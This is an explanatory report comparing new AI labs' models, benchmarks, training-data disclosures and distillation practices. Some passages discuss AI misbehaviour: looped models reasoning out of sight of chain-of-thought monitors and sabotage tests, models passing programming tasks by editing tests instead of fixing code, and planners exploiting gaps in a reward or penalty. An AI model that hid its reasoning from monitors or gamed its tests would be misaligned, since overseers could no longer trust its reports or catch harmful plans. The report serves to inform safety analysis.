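Reflection says Beam matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with a third to a quarter of the computation. It estimated computation as twice the active parameters times the average number of tokens the model writes. Beam's smaller active size accounts for a factor of about 1.7, so Beam must also write roughly half as many tokens. The formula ignores the computation needed for attention and for reading the prompt, as well as the cost of running the service, so it doesn't measure what a customer would pay. Marshall noticed that Reflection's efficiency chart leaves out DeepSeek, a lab known for efficient models.

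The familiar design of Inkling and Beam helps with safety because researchers can study them with tools built for other transformers and already know many of the ways such models fail. But the new labs' models can fail in the same ways, and Inkling's token routing would not stop someone from retraining it to drop its refusals. Any safety advantage these two labs have over established ones would have to come from training or from the company's conduct.

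### Where the models stand against the leaders

In July 2026 Thinking Machines published Inkling's results beside those of two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it never presented Inkling as the best model available. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, Inkling scored 77.6 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 82.2 and Claude Fable 5 95.0. The gap was wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where Inkling scored 29.7 per cent against 47.2 and 53.3.

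Inkling did beat both closed models on a test of following precise instructions. It also roughly matched the best models on ForecastBench, a test of predicting real events, when none of them could search the web. Thinking Machines had trained it to give accurate probabilities by scoring its forecasts against what happened. However, the lab ran the forecasting tests on a different version from the one it released.

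Beam was close to GLM-5.2 but well behind the best Chinese open models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, Reflection reported 80.1 for Beam, 81.0 for GLM-5.2 and 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Thinking Machines reported 82.7 for GLM-5.2 on the same test. The two labs' figures for GLM-5.2 therefore differ by 1.7 points, more than the 0.9 points between Beam and GLM-5.2 in Reflection's results. A difference of that size is much too small to explain Beam's 10.5-point gap to DeepSeek. The gap was larger still on DeepSWE, a harder programming test, where Beam scored 44.4 and DeepSeek 74.2.

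Inkling 2 Small, which followed in November, came much closer to the best open models. It has 594 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token. Thinking Machines reported that it scored 72.1 per cent on DeepSWE, above Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 68.5 and Muse Spark Open at 60.0, but below an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 77.0. The lab also gave models ten hours to speed up 69 programs that run on graphics chips. Inkling 2 Small solved 54 on average, against 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The new labs' models trailed the leading closed models, but by November the gap was modest on some coding work.

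Models are often compared by their scores on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. The firm rescaled the index between the summer and November, so scores from before and after the change can't be compared. In the summer, Inkling scored 41 and Inkling-Small 40, The Decoder reported. Inkling 2 Small scored 31 in November, though it is clearly stronger than the earlier models, and Thinking Machines says its score far surpasses theirs.

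### Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times

The lab's most unusual released model is Inkling 2 Mini, a small model that came out on 20 November. It has 24 layers in four blocks of six, according to the Russian report *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026). The first and last blocks run once for each token, and the two middle blocks run three times, so each token gets 48 layers of processing from the parameters of 24. This design is called a looped transformer.

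Thinking Machines also kept only the 128 most-used of each layer's original 384 experts, according to *TML 发布循环 Transformer 模型 Inkling 2 Mini，多项表现在 100B 以内领先* from the Chinese outlet IT之家. The resulting model has 26.4 billion parameters and fits in about 20 gigabytes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes running the model on a laptop during a flight, where it built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes. Mini scored 48.2 per cent on DeepSWE, slightly more than Reflection had reported for Beam, which has 19 times as many parameters. The labs may have set up the test differently, so this doesn't prove that Mini is better at programming.

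Looping improved reasoning but not knowledge. In a research version that can run any number of loops, extra loops helped with long documents but not with tests of factual knowledge. Thinking Machines explains that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its total number of parameters, which looping doesn't change.

### Can people still read a looped model's reasoning?

Most current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or monitoring software can read these steps and may spot a dangerous plan. A looping model sends its internal vectors back for more processing without first putting them into words. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why this worries some people. Nobody can reliably read those vectors, so if enough of the reasoning moved into them, a model might plan something harmful while its written reasoning looked innocent.

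Raschka considers the fear exaggerated, calling looping a "tiny architectural tweak" in an article on OpenAI's Astra and arguing that it doesn't necessarily hide a model's reasoning. Depth seems a better measure of the risk than looping. Inkling 2 Mini, which uses loops, does 48 layers' worth of processing, compared with 66 layers in the original Inkling, which has no loops. By that measure, the looped model has less room for unwritten reasoning before it produces a token.

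But a developer can increase the number of loops without training a larger model. Thinking Machines trained its research version with at most five loops, yet its results on a test of step-by-step logic kept improving up to ten loops. If that version has the same layout as Mini, ten loops would equal 132 layers of processing. A limit that holds for today's released model could therefore disappear if a developer raised the number of loops.

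Thinking Machines tested some of these worries. Without writing any reasoning, the research model could handle tasks that take a person up to 16 seconds when it used one pass, rising to 37 seconds when it used three. More loops also shortened the written reasoning, though the lab found it stayed legible. In tests of sabotage during longer tasks, the model's scores did not trend upwards as the lab added loops.

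These results are mildly reassuring. A model that can do only 37 seconds' worth of human work without writing out its reasoning has little capacity for elaborate hidden planning. But that figure more than doubled with two extra passes, and a larger model would start with a higher one. The sabotage result is harder to interpret, because a laptop-sized model may be too weak to sabotage much with any number of loops. Legible reasoning can also leave out important steps. Written reasoning can shrink even without looping. The original Inkling's reasoning became terser and lost some grammar during reinforcement learning, because training penalized it for each token.

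Looping doesn't distinguish Thinking Machines from established labs. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI built Astra as a looped transformer. Unlike OpenAI, Thinking Machines released its research model, so outsiders can vary the number of loops and repeat the experiments, which is more useful for safety than reassurance from the lab itself.

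### AMI Labs wants to predict in an abstract space

The best guide to AMI Labs' approach is LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which he wrote while at Meta. He proposes that a machine should learn how the world works largely by watching it, and then plan by predicting the effects of its actions.

LeCun's design for such a world model has two main parts. An encoder turns the current scene into a vector, and a predictor takes that vector and a proposed action and predicts the vector for a later scene. Training reduces the distance between the predicted vector and the one the encoder produces from the real later scene. The more obvious approach is to train a network to predict the next frames of a video pixel by pixel, but this uses much of the network's capacity on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

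Training measures prediction errors only in this abstract space, so the encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the approaching car. But it could also give every scene the same vector, which would make every prediction correct but useless. Training therefore needs a safeguard, such as a penalty when the vectors for different scenes become too similar.

To choose an action, the system runs many possible plans through the predictor, scores each predicted outcome, and carries out the plan with the best score. Meta, an established lab, had already tried a version of this with V-JEPA 2 in 2025, before LeCun left. The model learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it could then do simple tasks, picking up and placing objects, in laboratories that were not in the training data.

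This design could make safety easier. In LeCun's proposal, people write part of the cost function by hand and training can't change that part, so a rule against injuring anyone would apply to every plan. A language model's goals are much harder to locate, because they are spread across billions of parameters. Engineers could also measure how often the proposed system's predictions were wrong.

It is hard to turn "injuring anyone" into a number that the system can calculate from an abstract vector, and the encoder may have discarded the detail needed to do it. A planner that searches thousands of options for the lowest penalty will also tend to find the cases where the penalty is wrong. Its intermediate steps are vectors, so there is no written reasoning to read. With world models, safety work would mostly shift from shaping a model's habits to defining its penalties and checking its predictions.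 That might still be progress, since prediction errors are easier to measure than motives.

### Ineffable wants to learn without human text

Silver's earlier work shows how a system can learn without human examples. In 2017 Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of a game. Its neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search program used those estimates to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network alone would have chosen. AlphaZero played against itself, and training adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. The improved network made the next search stronger. Within 24 hours AlphaZero could beat the leading programs at chess, shogi and Go.

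Board games have perfect simulators and undisputed results, but most real-world tasks have neither. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton suggest that AI systems learn from real-world measurements. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, while the user's feedback adjusts which measurements matter.

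Leaving out human text could remove some dangers, because the system wouldn't absorb instructions for making weapons or the many examples of deception in human writing. Silver and Sutton add that people could gradually correct a reward when they saw signs of trouble, and that learning from real events takes time, which might slow sudden leaps in ability.

They also concede that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to step in, and that systems that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. A system that has never read human text would also miss what people take for granted about how to behave. The reward would have to supply much of that, and a strong learner will exploit any gap between the reward and what people want. A health assistant that learned from heart rate alone might advise its user never to exercise. Beam began with human text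 and still found tools its makers hadn't trained it to use, which is a mild warning. Ineffable's approach seems the riskier of the two alternatives because so much depends on choosing the right reward.

### Safe Superintelligence has described a problem but no method

It is not publicly known whether SSI's models are transformers. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said current models generalize much worse than people, meaning they need far more examples and handle unfamiliar situations less well. He had ideas about the cause but declined to discuss them in detail.

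Sutskever also suggested that some worries about superintelligence are about unreliable generalization. A model might learn human values from its training examples but apply them badly in a new situation. If he is right, a system that generalized as well as a person might be both more capable and easier to align. This idea fits SSI's promise to work on safety and capabilities together.

A system that learns values from a few examples could also learn to write malware from a few. The system Sutskever describes would keep learning after release, so a test before release would cover only what it had learned by then. SSI has not explained how it would test such a system.

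## Where the training data comes from

Two labs can build quite different networks, train them on the same text, and end up with models that have the same knowledge and gaps. A lab that wants a different model therefore has to think about data as well as design.

Most pretraining text comes from the public web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, regularly copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away, and some developers also run their own crawlers. Code comes mainly from public projects on GitHub. Developers license or buy books, journals and other collections that aren't free to download.

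Post-training uses less human-written material than pre-training, but each piece costs far more. Contractors, often subject experts, write and grade answers. A company may also train on its users' conversations. For reinforcement learning, a lab needs training environments, which it can download, buy or build. Each environment combines a task, a computer to do it on and a program that scores the result.

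In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI explains how it turns a software project's history into a training environment. It picks a past change to the code and restores the project to the version just before that change. An AI agent installs whatever the project needs and writes a scoring program that the old code must fail and the new code must pass. The model in training gets the old code and a description of the change, and it receives a reward if its version passes.

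Such environments can change a model a great deal without new pretraining. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its models improved through post-training alone.

### Inkling's data document, item by item

Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, as Willison noted at its launch. In the model card, the company sorts the sources into public data, data from third parties, and synthetic data, which a model writes or alters, but it doesn't give the proportions.

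The card links to Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation*, whose nine short items describe the company's general practices, not any particular model.

| Item | What Thinking Machines discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, data from partners, and data it generates itself | The names of the datasets and partners |
| Purpose | Broad abilities in language, reasoning, images, audio and video | Which data serves which ability |
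| Types and amount | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video | The total for each model and the share of each type |
| Copyright | Some public-domain material, and some that may be protected | How much of each, and on what terms |
| Acquisition | The open internet, public repositories and third parties | Whether it ran its own crawler, and who supplied the rest |
| Personal information | Possibly included, such as details people share online or with the company | Whether this covers customers' conversations or files |
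| Cleaning | May include removing duplicates and junk | The filters, and how much they removed |
| Dates | Collection began in 2025 and continues | The cutoff date for any model |
| Synthetic data | The company generates and uses it | How much, for what, and which models wrote it |

Almost any developer could truthfully make most of these statements, so they do little to distinguish Inkling from other models. The most important gap is under synthetic data, where the document does not mention that another company's model, Kimi K2.5, generated some of Inkling's post-training data. Thinking Machines has said so elsewhere.

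The cleaning item matters for safety too. According to the model card, filtering may serve "to advance safety or other objectives". Removing detailed instructions for making weapons from the training data would reduce what Inkling could reveal after someone trained away its refusals, but outsiders can't tell whether Thinking Machines did this.

### Beam's data, down to the percentages

Reflection discloses much more. Beam was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 35 per cent were English web text, 35 per cent code, 24 per cent science, technology and mathematics, and 5 per cent web text in other languages. Only 13.7 trillion of the tokens were unique. Reflection repeated the material it valued most, so the average piece of code appeared 2.3 times and the average piece of English web text 1.5 times.

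Reflection started with 245 billion web pages from Common Crawl and other providers. Removing exact copies left 97 billion documents. The English part, not counting technical pages, came to about 101 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies cut that to 47 trillion, simple rules about features such as document length cut it to 15 trillion, and a classifier trained to recognize good writing cut it to 6.7 trillion, less than 7 per cent of the 101 trillion.

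Between pretraining and post-training, Reflection trained Beam on about 950 billion more tokens. To produce some of this data, several open models rewrote academic papers, licensed textbooks and GitHub projects as worked problems, tutorials and discussions. Reflection says it used several models so that no single model's quirks would dominate.

For reinforcement learning, the company gathered several million tasks and kept nearly a million of the hardest and best. Its programming tasks came from seven named open collections, including SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, and from vendors and its own software. It found the vendors' tasks good but expensive. It rejected the open collections of command-line tasks because their quality was too low.

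Reflection doesn't identify its web-data providers, the publishers of the textbooks, or the vendors of its coding, command-line and mathematics tasks. Deutscher reported that Reflection released weights, fine-tuning recipes and measuring tools, but according to Turing Post it did not release the complete pretraining data. Outsiders therefore cannot yet verify the percentages, but they are still useful because Reflection has committed to specific figures that an auditor could one day check.

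The other four labs have no model whose training data they could describe. If Ineffable built a system that learned without human text, it would have almost no training data in common with any other lab's models.

### How established developers compare

Microsoft, an established company, makes one of the strongest claims to training on different data. Its report *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, with no synthetic data from language models. The company used its own crawler and Common Crawl, and avoided ready-made open datasets. It says it did not pretrain on private customer data unless users had opted in or an agreement covered the use.

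Microsoft also gives a cutoff date for each source, from June 2025 for GitHub code to March 2026 for books and journals. But it withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers for "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons".

The Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, discloses the most about training data with its K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2 series. For K2-V2, a model with 70 billion parameters, the institute released the training data and a record of the whole training process. *K2-V2* (2025) breaks down a pretraining run of about 12 trillion tokens. The data includes 3.5 trillion words of English from 99 Common Crawl snapshots, 107 billion words of academic papers, and smaller collections such as court opinions and patents. The institute also names Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 as the model that wrote about 950 billion words of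 questions and answers based on web documents.

Even labs committed to openness can announce training data before releasing it. When MBZUAI (2026) launched six K2 Horizon models on 3 September, it said that each came with its training data. But the largest model's card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, listed the data and training code as still to come.

Among the incumbents, OpenAI discloses about as little as Thinking Machines. It trained GPT-5.6 on public web data, licensed data, and data from its users and human trainers, according to the newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, but gave few other details. Nvidia discloses more. For one of its Nemotron models, it lists more than 20 trillion tokens collected between 2013 and December 2025, in 20 human languages and 43 programming languages.

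| Model | Pretraining data | Main sources named | Deliberate use of model-written text | Data released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 45 trillion tokens, including images, audio and video | None | Yes, amount not given | No |
| Beam | 23.8 trillion tokens | Common Crawl, GitHub, open task collections | Yes, after pretraining | No |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 30 trillion tokens | Common Crawl, GitHub | None in pretraining | No |
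| K2-V2 | About 12 trillion tokens | Nearly all | Yes, about 950 billion words in pretraining | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 | Not disclosed | None | Not disclosed | No |

A company's age is a poor guide to how open it is. Thinking Machines and Reflection are both new and both promise some form of openness, but Reflection has given a far more detailed account. The developer that published its data is a university institute, and neither new lab has matched it.

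### Why different labs end up with similar data

Reflection, Microsoft and the K2 team all started from Common Crawl. It is the largest free copy of the public web, so a developer that wants trillions of tokens has a strong reason to use it. All three also took code from public repositories.

Labs also share methods for choosing the best pages. Reflection and the K2 team drew on the methods of FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages for educational value. Microsoft's web filters include rules modelled on those DeepMind developed for Gopher, an earlier language model. Labs can also download finished datasets. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* announced a model along with all the datasets and training environments behind it, which any other lab can use.

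Labs that start with the same web pages can still end up with different datasets. Reflection did not use the DeepMind rules at their usual settings because they removed a lot of good technical writing. They would have cut 80 to 88 per cent of the technical web text in Beam's data, a loss of about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13 per cent of all its unique data. Reflection instead wrote separate filters for each subject. It also tested two widely used quality classifiers on pages that people had labelled good or bad. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test, and a perfect classifier would score 1. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 0.52 and the other scored 0.65, so Reflection trained its own, which scored 0.91.

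The proportions of each source also matter, and developers struggle to predict their effects. For an earlier generation of its models, Microsoft compared a mixture heavy in science with one heavy in code. The science-heavy mixture made a small model better at predicting unseen scientific text, but the code-heavy mixture did better in a larger model. Two labs with identical lists of sources could therefore build noticeably different models, so a document that omits proportions, as Inkling's does, leaves out much of the important information.

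Labs' training data probably also overlaps because they share suppliers. A company that builds a difficult set of tasks has reason to sell it more than once, unless a contract forbids it. Some firms also select data for labs. Arcee, a small American developer, wrote its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) with the data-curation firm DatologyAI. Arcee trained its largest model on 17 trillion tokens of selected web text and synthetic data. A firm like DatologyAI could apply the same filters for several customers.

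It is unknown how much the labs in this comparison share suppliers. Thinking Machines doesn't name its partners, Reflection doesn't name the vendors of its main task collections, and Microsoft says confidentiality terms govern its third-party data. A few vendors may well serve all the labs, as is commonly believed, but these disclosures can't confirm it.

Shared environments would matter more for safety than shared web pages. If a vendor sold a programming task that a model could pass by editing the tests instead of fixing the code, every lab that bought the task and missed the flaw would train its model to cheat in the same way. Reflection tried to prevent this by having an AI agent attack its command-line tasks and discarding every task the agent passed by cheating. Another lab could buy the same tasks and skip that check.

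### Text from other models arrives with the web

A lab can train on the output of another company's model without using the model itself. People paste chatbot answers into forums, publish AI-written articles and upload AI-written code. Web crawlers copy this material along with other content, and it often isn't labeled as AI-generated.

Quality filters may not remove AI-written text. Reflection trained its quality classifier on several hundred thousand documents judged by a strong language model. Such a classifier probably gives high scores to clear, well-organized pages, and chatbots write many of them. Reflection's main description of its web filtering doesn't mention a step for removing AI-written text.

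Even a small share of chatbot-written text can amount to a lot of training data. If chatbots had written 2 per cent (an invented figure) of Beam's 5.5 trillion unique tokens of English web text, that would be about 110 billion tokens, more than the 100 billion Reflection used in the stage that trained Beam to handle very long documents.

Microsoft tried to keep such text out by filtering its data for AI-written content and excluding Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. But it doesn't guarantee that it removed all of it, and the web pages it collected run up to September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. A filter that removed every suspicious page would also remove some human writing. Microsoft also used a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to find documents with similar meanings, so another company's model affected which text MAI-Thinking-1 was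 trained on, although it didn't generate any of that text.

The K2 team treats the number of years a document has stayed online as a sign of quality and repeats long-lived documents more often. The team chose this rule to improve quality, but it should also favour text from before chatbots became common.

Accidental exposure to another model's answers makes similarities between models harder to interpret. If Beam used a phrase common in ChatGPT's answers, or even identified itself as ChatGPT, that alone would not prove that Reflection had deliberately trained it on those answers. Such exposure may also give a new lab's model some of an established model's errors and refusals, even if the lab wants neither.

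### What outsiders can measure

Public documents can show that two labs used the same source, but rarely how much of the same text they kept. Researchers have built a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, about ten times as many as Beam's entire pretraining run used. Two labs could each select a small part of Common Crawl and share nothing, though they probably agree on many of the best pages.

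Anyone can search K2-V2's training data for a particular document. With Inkling and Beam, outsiders can only look for signs that the model was trained on it. Because both have open weights, a researcher can give either model the start of an obscure document and calculate how much probability it assigns to the exact words that follow. An unusually high probability suggests that the training data included the document or a copy of it. A low probability is only weak evidence that it didn't, because models don't memorize most of their training data.

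The labs could do far better. A standard measure of overlap, called Jaccard similarity, divides the number of documents in both collections by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two labs each had 10 billion documents and shared 6 billion, the result would be 6/14, or about 0.43. Weighting each document by how often the model trained on it would be better still, since Beam trained on some of its data several times.

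Labs could do this without publishing any text. Reflection already finds near-copies by reducing documents to short numerical signatures, and two labs could compare signatures instead of documents. The comparison would underestimate the overlap because, as Reflection acknowledges, the method can miss paraphrases and translations. The labs would have to disclose separately which vendors they used and which models wrote their synthetic data, since comparing web pages wouldn't reveal either.

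Reflection is unusually well placed to measure how much Beam's training data overlaps with K2-V2's public data, and could do so without another company's cooperation. Before pretraining began, it fixed the data and its exact order, with a record linking every stretch of text to its source document.

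## Training on the outputs of other labs' models

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The developer chooses the teacher, the questions and the number of answers, whereas a web crawler may pick up chatbot text by accident. Large labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). A student trained on another company's model may also inherit some of that company's decisions about how a model should behave.

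### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest form uses only the teacher's written answers. The developer sends many prompts to a strong model, pairs each prompt with the answer, and trains the student on the pairs, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* describes. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers this penalty:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the same penalty used in pretraining, applied to a teacher's answers. The method doesn't require the teacher's weights.

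A written answer shows which token the teacher produced, but not how likely the alternatives were. The second form of distillation uses that extra information. Teacher and student read the same text, and at each position training reduces the gap between their probabilities, which developers usually measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σᵥ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, q is the teacher's probability, and the result is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Developers often soften the probabilities first with a setting called temperature. For example, if the teacher gives three possible words probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13 by taking square roots and rescaling. The student then learns more from the less likely words. This method needs the teacher's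 probabilities, which a lab can get from its own models or from open-weight ones, but rarely in full from a closed service. It is also simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

Both methods have a weakness, because the student practises only on text that the teacher wrote. Once the student makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation that its training never covered. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the attempts. The teacher then scores them, and training closes the gap, as Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL* explains. A common objective reverses the two models' roles in the formula:

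KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The penalty is now large when the student gives a token a much higher probability than the teacher does. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the log ratio is about 2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the log ratio is slightly negative, so the token adds no penalty. Hugging Face found that on-policy distillation works better than training on fixed examples, but it is hard to run efficiently because the student must keep producing new text for the teacher to score.

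### Kimi's part in Inkling

Thinking Machines used the first form for Inkling. The company said at the launch that post-training began with supervised training on synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5", before the long run of reinforcement learning. Press reports differed from this account and from each other. Axios put the supervised training in the final phase of training, and The Indian Express put it in pretraining.

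The company called this step a bootstrap. A model that has only been pretrained rarely solves a long task or uses a tool correctly, so reinforcement learning has almost no successes to strengthen. After the model is trained on worked examples from a capable model, some of its own attempts earn a reward.

Thinking Machines said that the bootstrap took a small fraction of the compute and that most of it went into reinforcement learning. That is easy to believe, since a million examples of 10,000 tokens each (both invented figures) would be 10 billion tokens, or about 0.02 per cent of the 45 trillion in pretraining. But compute is a poor measure of influence, because the bootstrap shaped Inkling's first attempts at a task, and reinforcement learning selected among attempts that developed from them. A habit that neither helped nor hurt the score could have survived all 30 million attempts. Other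 habits clearly didn't survive, since Inkling's reasoning became much terser during the run.

Other companies' models may also have done more than write the first examples. Thinking Machines' *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a standard European form, has a field for specifying which models generated the developer's synthetic data, if they are on the market. The company answered that "internal models and third party models" helped with tasks including augmentation, evaluation and writing examples. It named none of them, although Kimi K2.5 was on the market and the company named it in its launch post the same day. Evaluation could include selecting which examples are good enough to keep. A model used this way would influence what the new model learned, even if it wrote none of the training data.

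The form does fill some gaps in the company's general data documentation. Thinking Machines lists Common Crawl as a source, confirms that it used web crawlers, and says it did not train Inkling on users' data.

### Did Inkling 2 keep the promise?

Thinking Machines said its next model would use "fully self-contained post-training data", according to The Indian Express. Inkling-Small does not fairly test this claim because the lab previewed it alongside Inkling and gave it the same post-training. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, is the first model of a new generation.

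It is still unconfirmed whether the promise was kept for Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines credits the model's coding ability partly to a better pipeline for synthetic data and to its AI graders, but that account doesn't identify the models that wrote the data or did the grading. They may all have been the company's own, or some may have been other labs' models.

The promise is also vague. "Self-contained" could mean that no outside model wrote the answers, or that none graded them either. The promise could even be true while some of Kimi's influence remained, because Inkling, which learned from Kimi, could write the first examples for Inkling 2. A clear statement would list every model that wrote, rewrote, selected or graded post-training data, and the share of examples each one handled.

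### Teachers from inside the company

Reflection used distillation at a different point. According to its technical report, it trained one version of Beam for safety and another for capability, then distilled both into a single model. The two goals conflict during training. Refusing a programming task earns no reward, so training only on such tasks does nothing to preserve a model's tendency to refuse. With separate teachers, a lab can train each skill as far as it likes, then choose the balance between them when it combines the models.

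Reflection used only its own models as Beam's teachers at that stage. At an earlier stage, however, Beam was trained on papers, textbooks and code that several open models from other labs had rewritten. Rewriting probably passes on less of a model's behaviour than answering questions does, because the source document supplies most of the content. Answers to questions also reflect whether the teacher tends to help, how much it explains and when it expresses doubt.

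Microsoft made the strictest choice of the three companies. It trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling any third-party model and used no model-written text in pretraining. Its stated reason is the principle that abilities should be "learned, not inherited". Microsoft says imitation builds abilities faster but produces a model that is less robust and harder to steer through long reinforcement learning. Unlike Inkling, the model had no bootstrap before reinforcement learning and had seen no examples of written reasoning.

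Microsoft does distill from its own models. *MAI-Thinking-1* describes three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, which the company consolidated into one. Microsoft also used OpenAI's tokenizer, the fixed list of about 200,000 word pieces into which a model divides text, but using a tokenizer doesn't involve training on another model's outputs.

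Microsoft doesn't seem to have lost much by avoiding other labs' models. MAI-Thinking-1 is about the same size as Inkling and scored 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, against Inkling's 54.3. On the 2026 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 94.5 per cent against 97.1. Each company ran its own tests, so differences this small mean little. Still, the scores suggest that bootstrapping from Kimi saved Thinking Machines time but wasn't the only way to reach this level of performance. Microsoft is also far richer, and time may matter more to a lab that has yet to release its first model.

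### Anthropic's allegations against Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of running campaigns to extract Claude's abilities for their own models. It said the labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

| Lab | Exchanges alleged | Share of the total | What Anthropic says the lab wanted |
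|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading, and acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic traced Moonshot's campaign through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also accused the company of later trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was watching MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours nearly half of MiniMax's traffic had moved to the new model.

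Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is well placed to count exchanges and perhaps to identify who sent them. It can't see what the labs did with the answers, so it is inferring that the labs trained on them, which is reasonable given the volume and the repetitive prompts. Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, and its post includes no response from the three companies. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since the labs compete with it and it uses the case to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

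The numbers are also hard to interpret because an exchange is only one request and one reply, and a coding agent may need dozens to finish a task. At 50 exchanges per task (an invented figure), Moonshot's 3.4 million would come to 68,000 completed tasks. That would be a useful set of examples for supervised training, but much smaller than the 30 million attempts in Inkling's reinforcement learning.

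Some critics called the complaint hypocritical. AI companies have trained on other people's writing without asking, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic responds that distillation is legitimate in itself, but that it objects to competitors taking abilities from Claude without permission.

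US officials took up the issue quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) described growing concern in the US that Chinese firms were gaining an improper advantage, and OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee earlier the same month. In April Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said the government would share information with US companies and look for ways to hold those responsible accountable. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. By November a headline in The Business Times described a "distillation crackdown" and chip restrictions as threats to Chinese developers.

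Anthropic also claims that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This makes sense for the kind of data it describes, because if a lab collects only Claude's solutions to programming problems, its examples contain almost no refusals for a student model to imitate. For the same reason, a new lab that distills with permission has to build its own safeguards. A student can still end up with better safeguards than its teacher. In Thinking Machines' own tests, Inkling did better than Kimi K2.5 at refusing requests about weapons and violence.

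### From Claude to Kimi to Inkling

Together, these accounts suggest a chain in which Kimi was trained partly on Claude's outputs and Inkling partly on Kimi's. The evidence is stronger for one link than for the other.

| Link | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot collected Claude's answers | Alleged by Anthropic | Published records, and Moonshot's side |
| Moonshot trained on those answers | Alleged, by inference from the traffic | Evidence from inside Moonshot |
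| Kimi K2.5 was one of the models it trained this way | Speculation, since Anthropic names no version | Dates, and a list of K2.5's data |
| Kimi K2.5 wrote some of Inkling's first examples | Stated by Thinking Machines | How many, on what subjects, and which other models helped |

The overlap in abilities is weak evidence for the third link. Anthropic says Moonshot targeted tool use, coding and vision, and the abstract of *Kimi K2.5* (2026) highlights coding, vision, reasoning and work as an agent, but almost every lab wanted those abilities in early 2026.

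If every link in this chain held, some of Inkling's early behaviour might have come indirectly from Claude. That would weaken any claim that Inkling's behaviour developed independently of the incumbents and give researchers a reason to check whether the two models make the same mistakes. The chain would not show that Thinking Machines had used Claude or had known about Moonshot's alleged campaign. Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, and Anthropic's post doesn't mention Thinking Machines.

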